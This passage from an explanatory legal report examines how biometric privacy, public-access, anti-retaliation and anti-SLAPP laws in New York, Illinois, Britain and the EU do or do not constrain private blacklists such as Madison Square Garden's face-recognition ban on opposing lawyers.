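Other judges in New York do not have to follow Kaplan's ruling. A fan named Dowling has sued under the same clause over face recognition at Citi Field, the New York Mets' baseball stadium, and the defence is again that nobody sold the data. *Understanding the Scope of NYC’s Biometrics Law and its Implications for Businesses*, an article from a Cardozo law journal, describes the clause's scope as crucial in determining which biometric products can operate in the city. The scope matters less for the banned lawyers, because the pending city ban would forbid the scan itself, regardless of who profited.

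### The Chicago Theatre

The Garden's venues allow a rough comparison between a stronger biometric privacy law and a weaker one. In July 2022 the company had a policy that let it exclude opposing lawyers from its venues in two states, and the memo that NYSBA published lists the Chicago Theatre among them. In Illinois, however, the company needed a written release from each person whose face it scanned.

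The available evidence suggests that Madison Square Garden Entertainment did not scan faces in Chicago. Zahn reported for ABC News in January 2023 that the company could not collect data there the way it did at Radio City, because it did not obtain written consent. WIRED, which interviewed seven current and former members of the company's security staff, reported that the current system was in use at all of Dolan's New York properties. It also described the system at the Sphere in Las Vegas, but did not report its use in Chicago. StationLM's *Taylor Lorenz's Power User*, an automated summary of a podcast, does place the Chicago Theatre under the same surveillance system, but such summaries tend to merge separate facts, and WIRED's article does not support the claim.

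This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Zahn was a reporter explaining what the Illinois statute allowed. The company does not seem to have said publicly whether it scans faces in Chicago or, if it doesn't, why. It might have left the theatre out because the building is small and far from headquarters, or because Dolan's basketball and hockey teams play elsewhere.

However, the potential damages make the legal explanation believable. The Chicago Theatre has about 3,600 seats, and scanning one full house without releases would expose the company to $3.6 million in damages if it was negligent and $18 million if it acted deliberately. The 2024 amendment would not reduce either figure for a single night. The company only had to post a sign to do the same scan in New York.

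It is harder to establish whether the law protected any lawyer. Flink judged that the ban would be almost impossible to enforce without face recognition, and no lawyer seems to have reported being turned away in Chicago. But perhaps hardly any banned lawyers tried to attend a show there. According to WIRED, a lawyer for shareholders suing the company said in court that its security chief had taken photographs of 1,200 lawyers from the websites of more than 90 firms. If one in 200 of them went to a show at the Chicago Theatre in a given year, that would be six people, and a journalist might never hear about any of them.

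Other Illinois venues may have been less cautious. A fan sued the Chicago Blackhawks, an ice hockey team, for allegedly scanning spectators' faces without consent since October 2014 (Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy lawsuit proposes class of fans at Chicago Blackhawks games*). In September 2025 Jill Lichte brought a similar suit against the Chicago Cubs baseball team and its security contractors over two games she had attended that summer (Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Cubs, Wrigley Security Hit With Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025)). If these allegations are true, the prospect of damages did not deter two of the best-known teams in the state, though both would now be liable for them.

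### Consent as the price of a ticket

BIPA does not stop a venue from making consent a condition of entry, so an Illinois venue that wanted to run a blacklist could try to collect everyone's consent. The 2024 amendment made this easier by confirming that an electronic signature counts as a written release. A ticket website could show buyers a notice about face scans and ask them to sign before paying.

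A venue has to collect a release from every visitor, and many visitors did not buy their own tickets. Lichte went to both Cubs games as another ticket holder's guest. If 9,000 of an arena's 15,000 visitors arrived without having signed, and each took 20 seconds to read and sign a notice, the gates would need 50 more hours of work. Finishing that work within 90 minutes would require about 33 more gates.

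Phones could remove most of this burden. A team that sends tickets only through its app can make each guest accept the terms before the ticket appears. Children would remain a problem, because a child's parent or guardian has to sign. For a Girl Scout troop, the venue would need a signature for every girl, and the leader could not sign for the other parents.

A consent rule does little for the people on a venue's blacklist once the venue is able to comply with it. A fan who isn't on the list signs without thinking, because he would miss the game if he refused and signing seems harmless. A banned lawyer is excluded whether she signs and is recognised or refuses and stays at home, and the venue has complied with the law in both cases. She would learn from the consent request that the venue uses face recognition, but a sign already gives her that information.

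A rule like Colorado's, which lets people refuse a face scan and still enter, comes much closer to banning watchlists than its wording suggests. A watchlist works only if the cameras scan everyone, and the people on it would refuse. A venue could still use one if it persuaded the authorities that scanning is necessary to its service or falls under a security exemption.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule. Consent to a face scan must be explicit and freely given, and regulators generally do not accept consent that people had to give to get a service. A venue can offer a face-scanning lane if it keeps an ordinary lane open, but this would not help it catch opponents, who could use the ordinary lane.

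Employers have the strongest position because BIPA expressly allows them to require a release as a condition of employment. An employer can lawfully reject an applicant who refuses a face or fingerprint scan, and it does not have to explain how it will use the information beyond stating the purpose in the notice.

### Suspected thieves and scraped photographs

Most successful enforcement has concerned people whom shops suspected of theft, or companies that collect photographs on a vast scale, which shows the kinds of wrongs the authorities have been willing to pursue.

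In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The pharmacy chain had used the technology in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom staff suspected of wrongdoing. The FTC's complaint described one photograph on the list that produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 shops across the country. In another case staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

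The United States has no federal biometric statute, so the FTC relied on its general power over unfair business practices. It alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable care because it had used poor photographs, had not tested the system's accuracy, and had not trained its staff to expect mistakes. An arena that uses good photographs and confirms each match before ejecting a lawyer has none of these faults. The FTC could argue that excluding lawyers because of their colleagues' cases is unfair in itself, but it has not tested that theory against the Garden.

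The Rite Aid order did contain one rule that would help any blacklisted person. If the company later used another biometric security system, it would have to tell people when it added them to a watchlist, and again when it acted against them because of a match. That would raise p, the chance of a penalty. Rite Aid had little chance to apply the rule, because it closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

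Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold a search engine that could identify almost anyone by their face. Its main customers were police forces, but a client list that leaked in 2020 included retailers such as Macy's. The American Civil Liberties Union sued that year under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because the database included the faces of Illinois residents, none of whom had signed a release. Clearview argued that analysing public photographs was protected speech, but an Illinois judge let the case go ahead.

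In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. The exceptions mirror those in BIPA, including the one for banks. This may be the clearest case of a biometric privacy law making private blacklisting harder. The Illinois law took a powerful tool away from most private buyers nationwide because it let people in Illinois sue for potentially enormous damages. A separate class action ended in March 2025, when a federal judge approved a settlement giving people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

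The settlement bound only Clearview. Face-search sites such as PimEyes still sell to private users, and someone who runs a search from New York or Warsaw is harder to sue in Chicago. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of security camera footage, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's guidance, collecting images of particular people, or of a group chosen in advance, does not count as untargeted. Taking 1,200 portraits from the websites of firms that are suing a company would therefore probably be lawful under the AI Act, though the GDPR would still apply.

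The British company Facewatch runs a shared list for shops. A shop uploads the face of a suspected offender, and other subscribers nearby receive an alert if that person walks in. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that some of the company's practices broke the law. Facewatch agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, and to appoint a data protection officer. In March 2023 the ICO closed its investigation, accepting that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing and detecting crime.

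That decision left a lawful private blacklist in place, with rules about who may be on it. British law allows a company to process face data without consent where this is necessary to prevent unlawful acts and a substantial public interest justifies it. Suing is not an unlawful act, so a British arena that copied the Garden's policy could not use this exemption. British law therefore distinguishes thieves from opponents, and BIPA does not. CIPL, a privacy think tank with ties to industry, argued in an April 2024 report that biometric systems should be judged by the risk of each use, and it listed identifying individuals among the riskier uses.

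A rule about purposes still depends on the accuracy of shops' entries. In 2025 two branches of the discount chain Home Bargains ejected a Manchester woman because a Facewatch entry falsely accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll. The software had recognised her correctly, but she had paid for the goods. She cleared her name only after sending repeated emails and checking her own bank account. The mistake reached a second shop even though Facewatch's customers had followed a procedure that the regulator had reviewed.

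European regulators have disagreed about how far crime prevention justifies scanning the faces of people who are not on a watchlist. In 2019 Denmark's data protection authority allowed the football club Brøndby to scan spectators at its stadium for people it had banned, because it saw a substantial public interest in keeping hooligans out. Two years later Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.52 million for scanning customers to find people whom courts had ordered to stay away from its shops. A list limited to people under court orders is about the most defensible one a shop could keep, but the Spanish authority objected that the cameras also analysed everyone else's faces, including children's.

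### Names, paper and prose

The Garden revoked tickets as well as scanning visitors, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). No face-scan law covers ticket revocation. An Illinois team could cancel the season tickets on a lawyer's account, as the Garden did to Larry Hutcher, and BIPA would not apply because the team would not have measured the lawyer's face.

Biometric privacy law also doesn't cover written files, including the one Cox found on critics of face recognition. WIRED describes the security department's "work-ups", dossiers compiled from public sources on fans who had chanted against Dolan. BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier, so a folder of portraits is lawful in Illinois as long as people, not software, compare the faces.

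The act also excludes writing samples, as does the New York bill that NYSBA supported. The drafters probably wanted to reassure businesses that keep signed forms. But the exclusion now also covers the text that stylometry analyzes, so an employer could compare an anonymous complaint with years of its staff's emails without needing anyone's permission under these statutes. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested identified people without using any physical characteristics.

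General data protection law reaches much further than biometric privacy law. The GDPR and its British equivalent apply to any organised record about an identifiable person, on paper or on a computer. They give special protection to information about political opinions, trade union membership and biometric data used for identification. A company that kept the British builders' index today would need a legal basis for each card. The regulator could fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, whereas Ian Kerr, who ran the index, was fined £5,000.

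These laws exempt purely personal or household records and give journalists wide latitude. A campaign group that published its opponents' names could claim to be doing journalism, and a court would have to decide whether it was.

They also let people ask what an organisation holds about them. A British lawyer who suspected an arena of blacklisting her could demand a copy of her entry and would normally receive an answer within a month. New York and Illinois have no such general right. This right is more useful against a company that keeps proper records and expects a regulator to check them than against an organisation as secretive as Kerr's.

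## Whether public-access and anti-retaliation law prevents blacklisting

A biometric privacy law can stop an arena from recognising a banned lawyer, but it does not give her a right to enter. Public-access law can give her that right, and anti-retaliation law can penalise an owner who shuts her out because of a lawsuit. New York has had a public-access statute for theatres since 1941. It grew out of a dispute between theatre owners and critics.

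### The theatre critics' law

In 1915 the Shubert theatre company barred Alexander Woollcott, the drama critic of *The New York Times*, over an unfavourable review. Under the older cases a theatre could turn away even a ticket holder if it refunded the ticket and any related expenses. In *Woolcott v Shubert* (1915), the trial judge in the New York Supreme Court noted that under those cases the victim had to suffer "the humiliation and inconvenience without recourse". He thought a newer civil rights statute had changed this by promising everyone equal access to theatres. The Court of Appeals disagreed in 1916. It read the statute as forbidding exclusion by race, creed or colour, which left a theatre free to exclude a critic for what he wrote.

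The legislature reversed that result with section 40-b of the Civil Rights Law. *Is New York's Civil Rights Law a Backstop to MSGs Efforts*, by Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, the law firm that later fought Madison Square Garden, calls the section a "direct consequence" of Woollcott's defeat. That slightly overstates the connection, since the two were 25 years apart, but a newspaper columnist of the time celebrated the law as the end of an era in which owners barred critics. An appeals court upheld the law in 1942.

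Section 40-b requires the venues it covers to admit well-behaved ticket holders over 21, whatever the owner's motive. The ticket holder must arrive a reasonable time before the performance, according to the New York State Senate's *Wrongful refusal of admission to and ejection from places of public entertainment* (2014), and the owner cannot avoid the duty by offering a refund.

The section covers "legitimate theatres, burlesque theatres, music halls, opera houses, concert halls and circuses". It doesn't mention sports venues, and judges have treated the list as complete since the 1940s, when they held that it did not cover baseball grounds and racetracks. Davidoff Hutcher & Citron point to legislative history suggesting that lawmakers worried about illegal bookmakers, whom racetracks would have had trouble keeping out if they had to admit every ticket holder. That reason is weaker now that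 sports betting is legal in New York, and it never justified letting a basketball arena exclude a lawyer.

### Hutcher's lawsuit

Larry Hutcher and nearly 60 colleagues were the first to use section 40-b against the lawyer ban. Judge Lyle Frank of the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court, ruled on their case in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp* (2022). By then they had largely stopped contesting the company's right to refuse to sell them tickets or to revoke tickets in advance, but they still claimed a right to enter if they arrived with a valid ticket.

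On 14 November 2022 Frank granted them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. It required the company to admit people with valid tickets to plays and concerts at the Garden, its Hulu Theater, Radio City and the Beacon. An injunction requires harm that money cannot repair, and Frank found that missing a unique performance was such harm, noting that there is only one Radio City. He saw no rational basis for the policy except "to dissuade attorneys from bringing suit". Less than two weeks later, guards at Radio City turned away Kelly Conlon, whose firm was not part of the case.

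The order also left the company a way to keep lawyers out, because Frank allowed it to revoke a ticket until the holder presented it. A lawyer who bought a ticket in her own name could lose it the day before the event. A lawyer using a friend's ticket was safer, since the company would not know which ticket to cancel. But if cameras recognised her in the queue, staff might have time to tell her that her ticket was void before she reached the scanner.

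The Appellate Division, First Department, ruled on the case in March 2023, in *Hutcher v Madison Sq. Garden Entertainment Corp*. The five judges agreed that section 40-b of the Civil Rights Law required the company to admit the lawyers to plays and concerts. They held that the section covers the Garden on concert nights but not on game nights. They also refused to treat the company as a common carrier, like a railway, which would have given it less freedom to exclude people from any event. But they unanimously cancelled the injunction. The Civil Rights Law sets a money penalty for breaking section 40-b, and the judges applied the general rule that when a statute creates a right and names a remedy, that remedy is exclusive.

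The 2023 judges took that rule from the 1915 appeal in Woollcott's own case. One judge in that appeal was less sure. In the opinion reproduced in Cetient's *Woollcott v. Shubert*, he wrote that the penalty would be the critic's only remedy if it was "adequate to redress his wrong". The 2023 judges did not ask whether the maximum penalty of $500 was adequate. There is a good reason for their rule, since legislators who chose a penalty may not have wanted judges to add to it. But $500 in 1941 bought about what $11,000 buys today, and the legislature has never adjusted the sum for inflation, so a ticket holder limited to that remedy gets about a twentieth of its original value.

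Hutcher complained that the court was inviting lawyers to "get a check for $500 every time we are denied admission", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer banned from Madison Square Garden isn't entitled to injunction*. In April 2023, within weeks of the appeal ruling, the company turned his colleague Myron Rabij away from an event at the Hulu Theater although he had a valid ticket. Brooklyn Eagle's *Caught in the act* reports the firm's allegation that face recognition identified him and that one of the company's lawyers walked him out. In June Frank awarded Rabij $662.35, the maximum penalty plus the price of his ticket.

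Hutcher seems never to have collected the award. His firm's clients, ticket resellers whose lawsuit had led to the ban, resolved their dispute with the company, so the ban on the firm ended. Hutcher then dropped his case, saying he cared more about letting his colleagues go to the Christmas show than about continuing the fight, according to ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain*. The company still pursued its appeals. On 7 December 2023 the Appellate Division, First Department reversed Rabij's award as premature because the company had not yet answered the amended complaint. Hutcher's side did not contest this. The court also refused to dismiss the section 40-b claims, which the company had wanted removed because other banned lawyers might cite the ruling.

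The lawyers established that the ban broke New York law on concert nights, but the company paid nothing in that case for breaking it. Part of the reason is that a lawyer is excluded only while her firm's case lasts, so her interest in challenging the policy usually ends when the case does. The company expects to face more lawsuits, so it has a lasting interest in the outcome.

Two other suits were still open at the end of 2023. The concertgoers' biometric claim failed in May 2024. In the other suit, an injury firm sought an injunction after the company turned one of its lawyers away from a Mariah Carey concert. The March ruling had already made an injunction unavailable to anyone relying on section 40-b alone.

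### What a $500 penalty deters

In the example of the theatre and its reviewer, the expected penalty had to reach $169 to make the manager leave the reviewer off his list. That requires a 34% chance of having to pay if the penalty is $500, but only about a 1.5% chance if it is $11,000, the inflation-adjusted sum.

A reviewer stopped at the door knows that the theatre has refused him, and the theatre can hardly deny it, so he has a good chance of winning. But he has little reason to sue, because the penalty section does not provide for his legal fees, which would quickly exceed $500 if he hired a lawyer. Banned lawyers can avoid that expense by representing themselves.

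How much a penalty shortens the list depends heavily on how many people sue. In the example of the manager with 100 critics, excluding each critic is worth between $6 and $600 to him, and listing, identifying and removing one costs $31 before any penalty. If the theatre has a 5% chance of paying $500 for each exclusion, he lists 91 of the critics. If it is certain to pay, he lists 12, close to the nine he would have listed before face recognition. A modest penalty could replace most of the protection that critics lost when identification became cheap, but only if nearly every excluded critic sued.

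Two features of the penalty section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Penalty for violation*, could make a penalty more likely or more severe. First, an excluded person may assign the claim to any resident of the state, so one plaintiff could collect hundreds of claims. The Garden's security chief reportedly collected photographs of 1,200 banned lawyers. If each suffered one unlawful refusal in a year and assigned the claim, that plaintiff could sue for up to $600,000, though the company could reduce the total by revoking tickets early. Second, a violation is also a misdemeanour, for which a court can jail a manager or company officer for 30 to 90 days. Jail would worry an executive far more than a $500 penalty, but a prosecutor would have to bring charges, and none seems to have done so over the lawyer ban.

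The Garden turned Rabij away after the appeal judges had told it that Section 40-b applied, which is good evidence that such penalties do not deter a company of its size. The section is more likely to restrain a small theatre, because a few successful claims would cost it more than excluding a critic is worth.

### The liquor licence

The State Liquor Authority had a much larger penalty available, because it can suspend or cancel a venue's alcohol licence. Its rules require licensed venues to allow public access, and it charged the Garden, Radio City and the Beacon with breaking them by barring lawyers. If half of 15,000 visitors each spent $20 on drinks, a suspension covering 40 events would cost the arena $6 million in sales, and even a 1% chance of suspension would amount to an expected loss of $60,000. The rules also treat concerts and basketball games alike, unlike section 40-b.

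James Dolan's company sued to stop the proceedings. Kost reports that he called the agency "gangster-like". In November 2023 an appeals court allowed the investigation to continue, and a Garden spokesperson promised a further appeal against "an administrative agency that has run amok". The company lost the suit, so the agency could pursue its charges.

It dropped them in July 2026 as part of a settlement. Each of the three venues paid $10,000, the maximum for an "unauthorized corporate-change charge", meaning the company had changed its corporate structure without the required approval. The Garden called this an administrative error unrelated to its use of biometrics.

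The agency's spokesperson, Jade Kraft, said that nobody should read the withdrawal as an endorsement of any exclusion policy, and that the agency could still review future complaints. The agency is also considering whether its rules should "address licensed-premises access practices". Kraft's statement does not explain why the agency dropped the charges after spending more than three years defending its right to bring them. The review of its rules suggests that it may have done so because its lawyers doubted that the existing rules covered the ban. The company could have argued that every bar turns some people away and is still open to the public. A rule against any selective refusal would also have stopped bars from turning away drunk customers.

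The settlement can be criticized for leaving the main question undecided. No judge ruled on whether a licensed venue may exclude its opponents' lawyers, and the lawyer ban continued. Other venue owners can see that an agency pursued the best-known blacklist in the state and settled for $30,000 over paperwork. The company's legal bills were probably larger, and they may be the strongest deterrent to come out of the case.

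### American labour and whistleblower law

Workers who organise have stronger protection than theatregoers. The National Labor Relations Act, originally the Wagner Act of 1935, forbids employers to discourage union membership by discriminating in hiring or employment. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this protects job applicants, so an employer can break the law by refusing to hire a known organiser. The law also protects non-union workers who act together over pay or conditions. It does not cover managers, independent contractors, farm workers or domestic workers, and most government employees depend on other laws.

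A worker cannot take this claim to court himself. He files a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, normally within six months, and the agency's general counsel decides whether to prosecute it. In a case about hiring, the agency's lawyers have to show that:

- the employer was hiring;
- the applicant had suitable experience;
- hostility to unions contributed to the refusal.

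The agency first has to prove the employer's motive. If it succeeds, the employer has to show that it would have refused the applicant anyway.

The usual remedy is a job offer and lost pay, minus what the worker earned elsewhere. Suppose an employer refuses an electrician a job paying $60,000 a year, and three months later he finds one paying $50,000. He loses $22,500 in the first year. An employer who believes that a union would cost it $500,000 a year would find that worth paying, even if it were certain to lose the case. Because other earnings are deducted, the organisers who find new work fastest are also the cheapest to refuse.

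The board receives roughly 20,000 charges a year, so workers do use the law, but that number covers every kind of unfair practice, including disputes over bargaining. It is a poor measure of blacklisting, because a person has to suspect he was blacklisted before he can file a charge about it. The board also had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, so a worker who won before a judge in that period could wait a long time for a final order.

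Whistleblower statutes protect people who report wrongdoing, usually in one field. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers fraud at publicly traded companies, is among the most favorable to workers on proof. Workers have to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision against them. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the worker does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

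An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay and compensation for other losses, but it can take a long time. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray in 2012, and in 2025 an appeals court set aside the jury's verdict in his favour for a second time because of the wording of the judge's instructions. The US Labor Department receives thousands of retaliation complaints a year under this and other statutes. It formally upholds only a small share, though many more end in settlements.

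British whistleblowing law has a similar purpose. *Employment Rights Act 2025 overview*, a government summary, says the act makes clear that whistleblowing law covers workers who report sexual harassment. But outside the health service, whistleblowing law generally does not protect job applicants. A worker whom one company dismisses for reporting wrongdoing can sue that company, but she usually has no whistleblowing claim against other companies that refuse to interview her.

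### Britain's ban on union blacklists

Britain forbids blacklists of trade unionists as well as refusing someone work because of one. In 1999 Parliament gave ministers the power to ban these lists, but they put off using it because they saw no evidence that such lists still existed, although the builders' index was operating at the time. After the raid on the Consulting Association, ministers acted quickly. The regulations came into force on 2 March 2010, about a month ahead of schedule, according to Brightmine's *Government brings blacklisting Regulations into force*.

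The regulations generally prohibit compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of union members or activists whose purpose is to discriminate against them (Employment Cases Update, *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010*, 2010). Workers can complain to an employment tribunal if they were refused a job or an agency's services, or treated unfairly at work, because of a blacklist. They can instead sue in court for damages, including for injury to feelings, but cannot be compensated twice for the same conduct. A court can also order someone to stop compiling or using a list, and a person who only fears a future loss can ask for such an order.

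Under the regulations, if a worker presents facts from which a tribunal could conclude that the employer relied on an unlawful list, the employer must show that it did not. Compensation for a refused job was set at between £5,000 and £65,300.

These sums would have mattered to the builders if their victims had known whom to sue. About 50 applicants a year lost jobs because of the index. If all of them had sued successfully, the companies would have paid at least £250,000 a year, compared with the £164,000 they paid to run the index. If only 6% had done so, the same share as the regulator could match with an enquiry after the raid, the companies would have paid £15,000 at the minimum award and about £196,000 at the maximum.

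Few tribunal decisions under the regulations have been published. The blacklisted building workers relied mainly on other law in the High Court, because the index had closed before the ban began. The small number of decisions might mean that the ban deters employers, or that employers hide their lists better. In January 2025 the business minister Justin Madders told a committee of MPs that "Blacklisting persists", according to Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill (Sixteenth sitting) Debate* (2025), but he gave no example in that speech.

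Madders proposed widening the ban, and the opposition did not object. The resulting *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives ministers power to extend the ban to lists that were not made for discrimination but are later used for it. A site manager's record of who attended a safety meeting could become such a list. Ministers can also extend the ban to people other than employers and employment agencies, and treat a person who causes someone else to break the rules as having broken them. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, the change is also meant to cover lists created by predictive technology, such as software that scores applicants by how likely they are to organise.

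This power has existed since 18 February 2026, but it changes nothing for employers until ministers make new regulations. The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026) gives April 2027 as the date for the extended protections, based on the government's October update. Until then the 2010 rules apply.

The new power may not cover every predictive list. It concerns lists containing details of union members or of people who have taken part in union activities. Software could pick out applicants who have never joined a union but whose posts suggest that they might. If nobody on such a list had ever belonged to a union or taken part in union activities, an employer could argue that the ban did not apply.

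An employer may not need a list. At the $1 to $4 a profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, a company could have an agent investigate each shortlisted applicant, read the answer and store nothing. Refusing someone a job because of union membership would still be illegal in principle under an older British statute and the American act, but the applicant would have no record to find. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, writing about a different protection for strikers, said it is often difficult to prove that an employer acted solely or mainly because of a protected act.

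| Law | Whom it protects | Who has to prove what | What the winner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 40-b, New York | Ticket holders over 21 at plays, concerts and circuses | The ticket holder proves the refusal, and motive is irrelevant | $100 to $500 a refusal |
| National Labor Relations Act, US | Most private-sector workers and applicants | The board's lawyers prove a hostile motive, then the employer can show it would have acted the same way | The job and lost pay |
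| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US | People who report fraud at publicly traded companies | The worker proves the report contributed, then the employer needs clear and convincing evidence | The job, lost pay and other losses |
| 2010 regulations, Britain | Current and former union members and activists | The worker presents facts suggesting a blacklist, then the employer has to disprove it | £5,000 to £65,300 for a refused job, or court damages |

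### People whom none of these laws protects

These laws do not protect most of Dolan's opponents. Section 40-b does not entitle a banned lawyer to attend a Knicks game, and labour law does not help her because she is not the Garden's employee. New York's Human Rights Law forbids retaliation against anyone who has assisted in a discrimination case. That might help a lawyer whose client accuses the company of sexual harassment, but not one whose client slipped on the stairs or resold tickets, although the company bars both lawyers for the same reason.

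Critics have even less protection outside a theatre. The man whom the arena reportedly threw out over a "sell the team" T-shirt had done nothing that labour or whistleblower law covers, and section 40-b does not apply to basketball. These laws also do not protect a customer whom a shop refuses to serve because he posted an angry review, and the shop can generally refuse to hire him for the review too. New York protects employees' political activity outside work, but only running for office, campaigning for a candidate or raising funds, so a post about Charlie Kirk would not normally count.

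New York has, however, protected one group of customers who go to court. Since 2019 a landlord may not refuse a tenant because of a past or pending case between her and a landlord. Because tenants could rarely prove this motive, the law presumes it if the landlord checked her court records or ordered a screening report before turning her down, and he must then show that he had another reason. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and the penalty is $500 to $1,000, so it has some of the weaknesses of section 40-b. But a similar presumption would work well against arenas, because an arena that puts a lawyer's photograph on its watchlist has made a record that it was looking for her.

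## Whether anti-SLAPP law protects people who criticise a blacklister

Madison Square Garden can do more harm to a magazine by suing it than by barring its reporters from hockey games. In July 2026 the company sued *Wired*, its publisher Condé Nast and three journalists over an article about the company's files. Defending such a suit can cost a critic hundreds of thousands of dollars, even if the company has little chance of winning. Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to lower that cost by letting courts dismiss weak suits early and making the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees.

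### How the motion works

Suppose the theatre's reviewer writes an article about the manager's blacklist, and the manager sues him for defamation. In an ordinary case, the two sides might spend a year exchanging documents and questioning witnesses before a judge decided whether the claim had any substance. In New York the reviewer can file a special motion to dismiss instead:

1. The reviewer shows that the suit concerns public speech on a matter of public interest.
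2. Filing the motion stops the exchange of evidence, and the court has to give the motion priority.
3. The manager has to show that his claim has a "substantial basis".
4. If he cannot, the judge dismisses the claim and the manager pays the reviewer's legal costs.

The first step is usually easy because the law covers any subject "other than a purely private matter", according to FindLaw's *Actions involving public petition and participation; when actual malice to be proven*. The third step is much harder for the manager. The leading ruling, *Reeves v Associated Newspapers*, requires proof a reasonable person could accept as adequate. In *Black v Ganieva* (2025), the Appellate Division, First Department, added that a plaintiff must submit evidence, such as a sworn statement, and cannot rely on the allegations in his complaint.

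New York's law was much narrower until 2020. It protected people sued by developers and other applicants for public permits for opposing their plans, and it let judges award legal fees but did not require them to. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2019), the bill that became the present law, removed the link to permits and made fee awards mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

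In 2009 James Dolan, Madison Square Garden and the cable company Cablevision sued a New York blog, Cityfile, over a post headed "Jim Dolan to Kill Christmas in July?" The case ended with a retraction, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Dolan v. Cityfile* (2009). In *Jim Dolan Shows Why Anti-SLAPP Laws Are Good*, the project used the dispute to argue for a stronger statute.

### New York, California and the European Union

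California has had a broad anti-SLAPP law since 1992. The European Union adopted its own directive in April 2024, and member states had to write it into national law by 7 May 2026.

| | New York | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits covered | Claims over public speech on anything but a purely private matter | Claims over petitioning, or over speech on a public issue | Civil cases with a cross-border element, over participation in public debate |
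| What the plaintiff must show | A substantial basis, with evidence | A probability of winning, with evidence | That the claim is not "manifestly unfounded" |
| Exchange of evidence | Stops, with limited exceptions | Stops, with limited exceptions | Left to national rules |
| A plaintiff who loses the motion | Must pay the defendant's legal costs | Must pay the defendant's legal costs | Can be ordered to pay full costs, and a penalty if the suit was abusive |

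The European test protects critics the least of the three, because a suit can be weak without being manifestly unfounded. The directive also leaves out purely domestic disputes. If a French arena sued a French magazine in Paris over events in France, the magazine could be left without this protection unless France had chosen to go further than the directive requires.

New York requires plaintiffs to prove the most. Anyone who sues there over speech on a public matter has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In California, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to prove only that the publisher was careless.

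### The suit against Wired

*Wired* published "Madison Square Garden Kept a List of Gay Celebrities" on 9 July 2026, based on the customer records that hackers had released in June. According to West Side Spirit's *MSG Sues Wired Over Story That Claimed Arena Kept List* (2026), the article reported that the company had recorded the race, gender identity and sexual orientation of some prominent people, labelled 93 of them "LGBTQIA", and given almost 400 people a risk level. The company sued a week later.

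In its *Verified Complaint* (2026), MSG Entertainment does not deny holding this information. It objects that the article's headline and arrangement implied it used people's sexual orientation to rate or exclude them. It says staff added the orientation field to its customer database in August 2022 to help with invitations to Pride events, sales and donations. It also says there was no list of gay celebrities until the reporters made one by filtering about 40,000 records to find the 93.

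The argument about filtering is weak. Anyone who can search a database with an orientation field can produce such a list in seconds, so the company could make one whether or not its staff ever did.

The company has better evidence on exclusion. Of the 93 people labelled LGBTQIA, four (4%) had an entry in a field called "Threat Management notes", compared with 96 (9%) of the roughly 1,100 people labelled heterosexual. If staff treated both groups alike, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. There is therefore no sign that staff wrote more notes about people labelled LGBTQIA. But the company made this comparison only for the notes, not for the risk levels.

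It is also suing over television remarks by Noah Shachtman, one of the reporters, who said that the risk ratings were about "public image" rather than security and reflected whether a celebrity might criticise Dolan. On the radio, he said the company had rated the rapper Fat Joe a medium risk because of his association with another rapper, Jadakiss, who had criticised Dolan. If that is true, the company judged celebrities by their associates, as it did the colleagues of opposing lawyers. The company says the notes typically concern earlier incidents, the behaviour of someone's fans or associates, or doubts about identity. But it also argues that the database has nothing to do with its security systems, which is consistent with Shachtman's claim that the ratings were not about security.

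The company says it rarely excludes people and has permanently banned only about 120 in the past five years. That figure probably omits the lawyers, whose bans last only as long as their firms' cases.

*Wired* called the suit "baseless and ridiculous" and said it would keep covering Madison Square Garden. The Desk's *Madison Square Garden sues Wired over clickbait article* (2026), a trade report more sympathetic to the company, notes that the company does not dispute giving some celebrities risk assessments. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

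### What each side has to prove

*Wired* should have no trouble showing that the article concerned a matter of public interest. The company would then need evidence for each part of its claim. Because it is suing over an implication, it would have to show that the article as a whole conveyed the damaging meaning and that its wording suggests the authors intended or endorsed it. It would also have to show that the implication was false and that the defendants published it with actual malice.

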